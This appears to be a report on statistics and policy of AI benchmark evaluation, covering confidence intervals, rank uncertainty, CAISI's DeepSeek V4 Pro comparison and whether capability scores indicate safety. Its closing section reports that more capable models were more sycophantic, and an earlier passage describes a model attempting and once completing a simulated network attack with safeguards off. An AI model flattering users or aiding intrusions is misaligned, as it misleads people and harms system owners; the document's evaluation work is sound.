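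Miller also works through a 198-question case, with evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances of success. The smallest detectable gap in Miller's calculation falls from 13.2 points with one epoch to 7.5 with ten. However, the variance of the difference between the models' chances of success should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, and Miller mistakenly uses 1/9. The corrected gaps are about 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which is based on needing 969 to detect a three-point gap. The corrected number is 727. The advice is still sensible, and few expert benchmarks have close to either number of questions.

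### Related questions

All these formulas assume the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions that share a source. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

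Templates, which some test-makers use to produce fresh questions, cause the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of GSM8K problems from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary confidence interval stayed the same width, so in the second case it contained the true score only about half the time.

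The textbook correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions from each source and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74, which gives 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7. The 100 problems from ten templates therefore carried about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

With only ten templates, a tester can't estimate *ρ* well from the test itself. Resampling whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu got much closer to 95% by estimating *ρ* from other questions in advance. Some shared sources matter less. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the project a task came from typically explained only about 3% of the variation in results.

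### Ranking more than two models

With 22 models there are 231 pairs. If all 22 were equally good and the institute tested every pair at the 5% significance level, it should expect to find about 12 false differences. Abbas and colleagues warn that leaderboards which list average scores without error estimates go further and present every gap as real.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses Holm's correction, which checks p-values from smallest to largest. For 231 pairs, the smallest p-value (the chance of a gap at least that large between equal models) must be below 0.05/231, or about 0.0002, the next below 0.05/230, and so on until one fails. On the sign test, even a 13–0 split would narrowly miss the first threshold. An institute that only wants to place one new model among 21 others would correct for 21 tests, and a 10–0 split would pass.

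The results give a range of possible ranks for each model. If three of 15 models are significantly better than Model A and ten are significantly worse, A ranks fourth or fifth. In *TraceDance* (2026), a comparison of how nine models behave as agents, the 95% rank intervals sort the models into three groups. Claude Opus 4.8 is first, the next four rank between second and fifth, and the last four between sixth and ninth. Neighbours within a group aren't significantly different.

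*TraceDance* also shows why readers shouldn't judge a gap by whether error bars overlap. Claude Opus 4.8 has a pass rate of 33.5% (interval 28.7% to 38.2%), and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 29.3% (interval 24.8% to 34.0%). These intervals overlap a good deal, but the models ran on the same tests, and the interval for the difference between them runs from 1.7 to 6.6 points, so Claude's lead is clear.

The ranks also depend on what the tester counts as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on MMLU, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. When they counted all 570,000 graded answers for each model as independent, every model had a distinct rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The second analysis is closer to what most readers want to know because it allows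 for a new test with other subjects, while the first applies only to those questions and prompts.

Some of the gaps in the first analysis were also too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin in advance, such as two points, and testing whether one model leads by more than that. An institute could set the margin at the smallest gap that would change its decision.

### NIST AI 800-3: these questions or all such questions

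*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, also starts with the choice of population. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that might have been in the test.

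For the model with 20 coin-toss questions, the margin on benchmark accuracy is 2.2 points after one epoch and 0.7 after ten, because only those 20 questions make the score uncertain. The margins on its generalised accuracy are larger, at 4.2 and 3.6 points in the earlier table, because the choice of questions matters too. Someone checking whether two institutes' GSM8K runs agree needs benchmark accuracy, since both used the same questions. An institute that uses GPQA Diamond to judge scientific reasoning needs generalised accuracy.

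The report's main proposal is to estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that other sciences have used for a long time. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability *a* and the question's easiness *b*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*

As in item response theory, the method estimates a separate ability for each model. It treats each question's easiness as a random draw from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. To get generalised accuracy, the tester averages *p* over the whole curve, which also covers questions that nobody has written.

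Suppose a model has an ability of 3 and the curve of question difficulty has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The model has a 95% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, a 73% chance if the question is one standard deviation harder, and a 99% chance if it is one standard deviation easier. Hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it, so the model's generalised accuracy is about 87%.

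Keller and colleagues tested the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) on simulated data and on 22 leading models, using GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to NIST's *New Report*, the GLMM gave much the same generalised accuracies as simple averages, but with narrower intervals on GPQA Diamond. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For those pairs, the results support the claim that one model beat the other on the benchmark, but not that it is better at similar questions in general.

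The method also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were the hardest part of GPQA Diamond for these models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models, either because different questions are hard for people and models or because the labels are wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They were more consistent from run to run on each table question, so extra epochs would help more on the logic task.

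The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. A GLMM like the one above assumes that the questions are independent draws from a wider population, that their easiness follows a bell curve and that a question that is harder for one model is harder for all of them to the same degree. GPQA Diamond fits the first assumption poorly because its makers filtered the questions strictly. The wider population is therefore questions that would pass the same filter, not graduate science in general. The seven disputed answer keys could make the bell curve a poor fit, since a question with a wrong key appears extremely hard for every good model. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data, and NIST sees this as a way to find faults in a benchmark. If the assumptions are wrong, the narrower intervals may be too narrow.

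Simpler methods are often enough. The ordinary average, with the standard error from the start of this section, is a valid estimate of generalised accuracy if the questions are independent, and running several epochs makes it more precise. For benchmark accuracy, that standard error makes the intervals too wide. A tester measuring benchmark accuracy needs at least two epochs, because a single run can't separate the model's inconsistency from the differences between questions. The institute in the running example, with two models and one test, will get most of what it needs from a paired comparison over a few epochs. A GLMM is more useful to a body like CAISI, which has results for dozens of models on the same questions and may want to know which questions are causing trouble.

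## Combining benchmarks and publishing a government comparison

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on 1 May 2026, when it had results for 35 models. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. By CAISI's account, DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of only about two months. The estimates differ largely because they combine different benchmarks.

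### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI ran DeepSeek's model and three American models at "max" or "xhigh" reasoning effort and got these scores:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
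| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

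CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform developed at Arizona State University. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. OpenAI's FrontierScience mixes olympiad problems with open-ended questions at PhD level. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because its run had technical problems.

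CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks by their results. Choosing three of the nine benchmarks afterwards could change which model appears better. DeepSeek's model trails Claude Opus 4.6 by an average of 16 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but leads it by an average of three on FrontierScience, OTIS-AIME and SMT.

A dated public list of the suite's benchmarks would let outsiders check the commitment. The agency would still have to decide how to present the results. One of CAISI's charts sets the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report beside benchmarks "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models", a group that necessarily shows a gap because it is defined by one.

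For tasks that need an agent, CAISI used the ReAct agent built into Inspect, which alternates between reasoning and using tools. Every model had a budget of 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. Using the same agent keeps harness differences out of the comparison, though it may suit some models better than others. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the system prompt, the agent and the budget.

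CAISI's GPQA Diamond score matched the one DeepSeek published, so a configuration error on that test is unlikely. The match is weaker evidence about the agent tasks, in which a model makes many calls and has to carry its reasoning from one to the next. CAISI followed DeepSeek's advice on preserving that reasoning, but a fault in the agent's tools could have lowered the PortBench score without affecting GPQA Diamond. CAISI could have tested that part of the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published agent scores.

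### One scale for tasks and models

A plain average of percentages is misleading if some models took harder tests than others. To account for differences in difficulty, CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks using an approach inspired by item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. This approach estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together.

CAISI's version uses the same curve as the mixed model in NIST AI 800-3, with difficulty in place of easiness. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

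P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A program then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose Model A solves half the tasks on one test and Model B solves half the tasks on another. Those results alone don't show which model is more capable. But if Model C solves 76% of the tasks on A's test and 50% on B's, then B's test must be harder. B is therefore more capable than A, and C's two scores show by how much.

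CAISI expresses abilities in points, like the Elo ratings of chess players. Every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the rule as ten times the odds for every 400 points, which makes the factor for 200 points √10, or 3.16. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so tripling them doesn't triple the probability:

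| Weaker model's chance | Its odds | Odds for a model 200 points higher | That model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 50% | 1 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 90% | 9 | 28.5 | 97% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the table describes those two models almost exactly. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek's model, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. CAISI could add 1,000 points to every model and every task without changing any predictions, so it would be wrong to say that a model with 1,260 points is 58% more capable than one with 800.

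DeepSeek's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is too small to be conclusive. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the lead has a margin of error of about 54 points.

### What the single score assumes

The formula gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. If Opus 4.6 has a higher score than DeepSeek's model, it should have a better chance of success on every task. But DeepSeek's model beat Opus on all three mathematics tests and was well behind it on hacking. The combined score is therefore best understood as a weighted average of different abilities, and the weights affect how the models compare.

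CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, then divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Applied to the nine benchmarks in the table, that rule gives ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the total weight and each mathematics test a fifteenth. Averaging simple percentage scores with these weights puts DeepSeek's model 7.7 points behind Opus. Weighting the nine benchmarks equally puts it 4.8 points behind. CAISI's rule is reasonable, because otherwise adding a fourth mathematics test would make mathematics count for more. But the right weights depend on the user, and a chemist would want different ones from a bank worried about hackers.

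IRT may also be poorly suited to this kind of data. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmarks often depart from the human testing conditions for which the standard methods were designed. An exam board may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions. CAISI had 35 models, and one benchmark alone had 285 tasks, so it had to estimate each task's difficulty from very few attempts.

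IRT also produced the 32% in the table. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the hacking challenges and used the fitted curve to estimate its score on all 285. This can work well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes work by Kipnis and colleagues that reduced six benchmarks with 28,632 items to less than 3% of them. However, Stanford AIMS Lab advises that methods for filling gaps should account for why the results are missing. Using a random subset of the challenges would do little harm. But the estimate would be wrong if the missing challenges were those that took longest to run and DeepSeek's model was unusually good or bad at long challenges.

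### From points to months

CAISI expressed the gap in time by plotting scores against release dates and fitting trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models. The lag is the distance between the lines along the time axis. A model 400 points below the American line would be eight months behind if that line rose by 50 points a month, and ten months behind if it rose by 40. The estimate therefore depends on the pace of American progress as well as on DeepSeek's score. CAISI gives a margin of error for each model's score but none for the eight-month estimate.

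It also describes the result without relying on the lines, by saying that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. This comparison is easier to check and doesn't suggest that DeepSeek will need eight months to catch up with GPT-5.5. Catching up could take more or less time.

### What changed between the Kimi reports

CAISI used a simpler method in its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It listed percentages for seven models on eight benchmarks in four domains, with no combined score and no estimate in months. The report's overall comparison was a verbal summary, which called Kimi only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. "Modest" is a fair description of the average, but it does not reflect the difference between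 the two hacking tests. Kimi led by 14 points on CVE-Bench (50.5% against 36.7%) and tied with DeepSeek at 40% on Cybench.

Some of the tests also no longer distinguished between the models. All seven scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro. The May 2026 set of nine benchmarks excludes MMLU-Pro and includes harder or private tests such as PortBench.

CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the next Kimi model, K3, in July 2026. They tested only hacking, and the way K3 was hosted limited them to a few evaluations. They still placed K3 on an IRT scale, which measured only cyber capability. They warn that K3's interval is wider than the other models' because its score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. The score can't be compared with DeepSeek's 800 points, which cover five domains.

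The ExploitBench benchmark tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The benchmark has only 41 tasks, so that lead alone is weak evidence, but K3 also got further in a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

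The testers switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. A buyer or a security agency may find this result more useful than K3's place on the scale. The simulated network had no active defenders, though, so the result applies to small and poorly protected systems.

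### Small gaps and large gaps

Six of the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation use public questions: SWE-bench Verified, FrontierScience, GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics sets. On these, DeepSeek's model averaged slightly above Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, it was 14 to 17 points behind Opus and more than 30 behind GPT-5.5.

CAISI's explanation is that DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which its model does well, and that a broader suite gives a truer picture. It describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set as held out and uncontaminated, although the ARC set is "semi-private", which means a few outside parties may have seen its puzzles. CAISI doesn't accuse DeepSeek of training on public test questions, but a reader could easily conclude that DeepSeek did.

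A sceptic can accept every score in the table and still dispute the eight-month figure, on the grounds that the suite happens to give a lot of weight to tasks that DeepSeek's model does badly. CAISI wrote PortBench, assembled the hacking benchmark and chose the weights, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench for faulty tasks or for a scorer that favours one model's style. CAISI also has a stake in the result. A letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) praises CAISI for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones, as part of "our fight to maintain American leadership in AI".

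CAISI's own figures give some support to the point about weights. On the three benchmarks that appear in both its December and May reports, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat GPT-5 by 11 points (SWE-bench Verified), five points (OTIS-AIME) and four points (SMT). If the two models are level overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro must have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests. CAISI ran the two evaluations months apart and may have changed its settings, so the differences are approximate.

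Part of the contrast comes from measuring gaps in percentage points. On SMT, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek's model by only three points, 99% to 96%, but its odds of success are about four times as high (99 to 1 against 24 to 1). On PortBench, where it leads 78% to 44%, its odds are about four and a half times as high. Rounding makes odds near 100% very rough, but the SMT result shows how a large difference can appear as a few points on a nearly saturated test. Measuring in percentage points doesn't explain the whole contrast, because on FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, where scores are further from 100%, GPT-5.5's odds are only 1.3 and 1.5 times as high.

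DeepSeek's model performs much like American models of similar overall ability, which would be surprising if DeepSeek had trained on the public questions. GPT-5.4 mini was within seven points of DeepSeek's model on all six public tests and, like DeepSeek's model, fell far behind Opus on PortBench and the hacking challenges. Large gaps also appear on public tests. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on Cybench against GPT-5's 73.5%, though it beat GPT-5 on the mathematics test SMT. On ExploitBench, which is also public, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

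These comparisons suggest that the kind of task matters more than whether the questions are private. Hacking and program rewriting take many steps, and a model has to notice and repair its own mistakes. ARC-AGI-2 fits this pattern less well, because it needs no agent, yet DeepSeek's model was 17 points behind Opus. A score for GPT-5.4 mini would have been especially informative there.

Several fairly cheap experiments could separate the explanations:

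- Run all four models on new mathematics and science questions of the same difficulty. If DeepSeek's model had memorised public questions, its scores should fall more than the others'.
- Compare scores on ARC-AGI-2's public and semi-private puzzles, allowing for any difference in difficulty.
- Repeat PortBench with a larger budget and with an agent that DeepSeek recommends. If the gap closes, the set-up caused part of it.
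- Recalculate the lag with each benchmark left out in turn. If removing one of them changed eight months to five, readers should know.
- Let another institute run PortBench and read the logs under a confidentiality agreement.

CAISI could do most of this with models and tests it already has. On present evidence, DeepSeek's model seems to have been well behind the frontier on long agent tasks and abstract puzzles but close to it in competition mathematics, and the "eight months" figure averages these results.

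### What published results leave out

CAISI's evaluation gives readers more information than most published scores do. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information accompanied them. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run, usually the temperature or the maximum length of a reply. Every record for an agent test lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

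Developers disclosed less than independent testers did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent testers' records contained 16.6%. The database behind these figures collects results from leaderboards and other sources and may lack settings that a developer printed in a long technical report, so the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller.

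Most pairs of model and benchmark (98.2%) had a score from only one reporting party. Scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric. The share was only 7.2% across all pairs with more than one reporting party, so the higher figure should not be quoted without it. The threshold also does not account for chance, and a difference of two problems on a 30-problem AIME test is enough to cross it.

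Evaluation Cards, the reporting system that Reuel and colleagues built on this database, shows the same record in two ways. Researchers see which settings are missing or differ between two scores, while policymakers see a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. The system doesn't grade evaluators, and it accepts incomplete records because people tend not to use forms that require complete information.

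EvalCards, a separate proposal with a similar name, are short summaries that each cover a single model. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose that each card list the languages tested and give every score with its metric and prompting method. They also ask developers to name a team to answer challenges and publish a timetable for responding. Their example for a small Qwen model shows why blank entries are useful, because all its entries for safety tests and outside risk assessments are marked as not available.

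CAISI's report on DeepSeek does fairly well by these standards. It names the agent and the token budgets, which makes the agent scores much easier to interpret. CAISI followed DeepSeek's recommendations for temperature and reply length, but the report doesn't list the values, so readers have to look them up, and DeepSeek may have changed them since. A formal way to challenge results, like the one in EvalCards, would also be useful when a government publishes an unflattering score for a foreign company's model.

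### What governments withhold

PortBench would lose much of its value if CAISI published the tasks, because developers could train on them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from July 2026, asks evaluators to provide enough information for people to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. UK AISI says it would withhold material such as hacking datasets and details of successful jailbreaks, partly to keep tests out of training data.

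For PortBench, this would mean keeping the tasks private while publishing their number, how CAISI chose and scored them, and perhaps a few retired examples. CAISI said in May that it planned to release a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its scale.

CAISI's freedom to publish came into question in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models. The center was expected to keep testing internally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still came out on 23 July, so the pause wasn't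 complete.

Two former officials, quoted anonymously in the same story, said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead to findings being softened or suppressed. Others think it could bring the center more attention and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

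The reported pause followed an executive order of 2 June on advanced AI. The letter from the Office of Senator Ted Budd quotes the order's instruction to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. The order also lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd supported the security work but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible, since outside researchers build on its findings.

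The order also called for a voluntary testing framework, meaning a set of arrangements between companies and the government, not a harness. Companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the framework. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't released it.

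By then, the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued over the framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

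Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend, and the Canadian institute would do the same. The case is much weaker for withholding the general terms, such as which models the framework covers and what happens after a worrying result. Publishing them wouldn't help anyone attack a computer or prepare a model for a test. Without those terms, the public can't tell whether two companies received the same treatment.

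Partial publication also weakens the advance commitment CAISI made for DeepSeek. Fixing the benchmarks beforehand prevents an evaluator from choosing tests that make a model look bad, but officials could still choose which evaluations to release. If they published only those in which foreign models lagged, the overall picture would be wrong even if every report were accurate. The Kimi K3 assessment is a single case and doesn't show that this has happened. The center could largely settle the question by publishing a list of the models it has tested, with dates, even where it has to keep the scores secret.

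## What reasoning scores can say about safety

Suppose the institute runs GPQA Diamond on a new model, checks the run and gets 93%. To conclude that the model makes a chemical attack more likely, it must also infer that the model reasons well about science in general, that this ability extends to dangerous chemistry, and that somebody could use the model's help to do harm they could not do before. A good harness makes the score trustworthy, but each of these inferences needs its own evidence.

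### From a score to real-world harm

| Inference | Evidence it needs | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the test score to general ability | Agreement with other hard tests, on questions the model hasn't seen | Contamination or a faulty scorer |
| From general ability to ability at a dangerous task | Results on a safe test close to that task, such as DualChem for chemistry | Knowledge or skills that the general test doesn't cover |
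| From ability at the task to harm | Trials with people, and knowledge of what attackers lack and how defenders respond | Missing materials, clumsy hands, working safeguards |

Each inference from a reasoning score to harm adds uncertainty, even if it is reasonable. Suppose that, across many models, GPQA score correlates at 0.8 with general ability, general ability at 0.7 with ability at the dangerous task, and that ability at 0.5 with harm. If these relationships are linear and each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlation between score and harm is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. The score then accounts for about 8% of the variation in harm. The three starting correlations are invented, and the third would be very hard to measure because serious attacks are rare.

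CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives some evidence on the second inference. DeepSeek's model and Claude Opus 4.6 were a point apart on GPQA Diamond but 14 points apart on the hacking challenges. The four models evaluated ranked in the same order on both tests, apart from a tie at the bottom in hacking. GPQA scores were therefore a fair guide to the models' ranking in hacking but a poor guide to the size of the gaps between them. UK AISI also found that models' hacking skill differs greatly between areas of cybersecurity, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that a low score in one area doesn't show how much a model could help in another.

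Some evaluators decide what they want to infer from a test's scores before they design the test. They start with a risk model, a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm. In chemistry, the theory might be that amateurs can already find general descriptions online but get stuck when something goes wrong. The institute would then test how well the AI model helps a confused beginner solve problems, perhaps with questions taken from real beginners' conversations. GPQA would be a poor match because experts wrote its questions for other experts.

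The International Network has not settled whether evaluations should use risk models. According to UK AISI's summary of the San Diego meeting, a good risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario, but attendees noted that some evaluations, such as runs of public benchmarks, don't measure risk. Risk models are also hard to build, because general-purpose AI has too many uses to foresee, much depends on factors outside the AI model, and the details of an attack may be secret. If the risk model is wrong, evaluators will test for the wrong things. A general reasoning test doesn't assume any particular route to harm, so it may pick up a change that the risk model missed.

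UK AISI says in *Early lessons* that results can't become assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling, and it planned to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes a related but less firm point in its joint statement on risk assessment, which suggests estimating risk against set criteria or thresholds so that the result can guide action. UK AISI can run GPQA Diamond without a risk model, but it needs one before it can say that a score of 93% is dangerous and 85% isn't.

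A government that wants to make a test compulsory must also justify it. Irregular's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* summarises a paper, co-written by the company's chief executive, on when the burden of an evaluation is proportionate to the risk it assesses. The burden includes computing power, staff effort and delays to a release. One condition is suitability, meaning that the evaluation gives meaningful information about the risk. GPQA Diamond imposes very little burden, but on its own it would probably not meet the suitability condition for chemical weapons.

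### Uses that don't depend on the whole chain

Reasoning benchmarks can be useful in safety work even if nobody infers harm from the scores. Most obviously, they can show that a model is stronger than its predecessors. *Early lessons*, which dates from before February 2025, suggests using general capability benchmarks during training or after release to check whether a model has passed the previous best, and testing again after major changes, such as connecting a model to web search. Because nobody can write a test for every danger, a jump in general ability is a reason to look for dangers that have no test yet.

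A second use is to decide when expensive tests are due. UK AISI described three tiers:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests add work by hand, including some red teaming, in which experts probe the model. They take one to two weeks and follow if the light tests suggest a relevant jump in ability.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks. They involve full expert red teaming and sometimes trials with people.

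This was an ideal, and UK AISI hadn't settled how far a result from one tier could stand in for a result from the next. The danger is a false negative, when a cheap test clears a model that would have worried the specialists. Suppose three of this year's new models are dangerous in chemistry, and the institute's reasoning test has a 90% chance of flagging each one. If the chances are independent, the test has a 73% chance of flagging all three and a 27% chance of missing at least one. The institute could estimate its own miss rate by sending the specialists a few randomly chosen low-scoring models.

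The third use is to check the test set-up. According to Arcadia Impact, people use Inspect Evals to run a benchmark before a testing exercise, to confirm that the set-up works for a new model, and during the exercise, to make sense of an odd result. The users include UK AISI and CAISI, but Arcadia Impact doesn't specify which users do what. CAISI's reproduction of DeepSeek's GPQA score is one documented case. At UK AISI, Ole Jorgensen of the chemical and biological team told Arcadia Impact that the collection made it quick to test hypotheses about new models. Michael Schmatz said that the autonomous systems team "used to" run public tests of general capability "quite a bit", which may mean that the tests had become less useful to that team by 2025.

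An equipment check is the safest of the three uses, because it works even on a saturated benchmark and requires no claim about harm. UK AISI advised against drawing strong conclusions about danger from automated tests alone. It also thought the science was too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measured capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether benchmarks described as safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models, including Llama-3 70B, on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capability score.

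Next they compared each model's rank in capability with its rank on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
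| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Expert science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

GPQA is on the list because researchers had used it to study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. The 77.7% figure supports the first inference, since GPQA evidently measured much the same thing as other capability tests. The institute can't assume that the figure still holds among today's leading models, which score so close together on GPQA Diamond that small errors can change their ranking.

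The results at the top of the table undermine the use of these benchmarks as evidence of safety. A developer that trained a bigger model in 2024 could expect a higher TruthfulQA score without doing any work on honesty. Ren and colleagues call presenting a capability gain as a safety gain "safetywashing". Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias. Scores on its ambiguous questions had a weak negative correlation with capability, but scores on a second set, in which the text supplies the answer, had a correlation of 76.8%. Google DeepMind reported the second set as a safety measure, although BBQ includes it as a comparison.

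A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because more capable models may really cause fewer accidents, as Ren and colleagues accept. But evaluators can't tell from a rising score on such a benchmark whether safety work contributed anything. The 26 models all came from one period, and developers have changed their training methods since.

Princeton University researchers found that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, which suggests that some safety-related properties still don't improve automatically with capability. They measured how agents behaved across repeated and altered runs, which the 2024 table doesn't cover, so their work extends Ren and colleagues' argument but doesn't replicate the earlier result.

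### What a model can do and what it will do

More capable models in the 2024 study were better at recognising moral considerations but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that this reflects the difference between what a model knows and how it tends to behave. ETHICS, like GPQA, tests whether a model can identify the right answer, while the sycophancy test measures how it responds when a user favours a wrong one.

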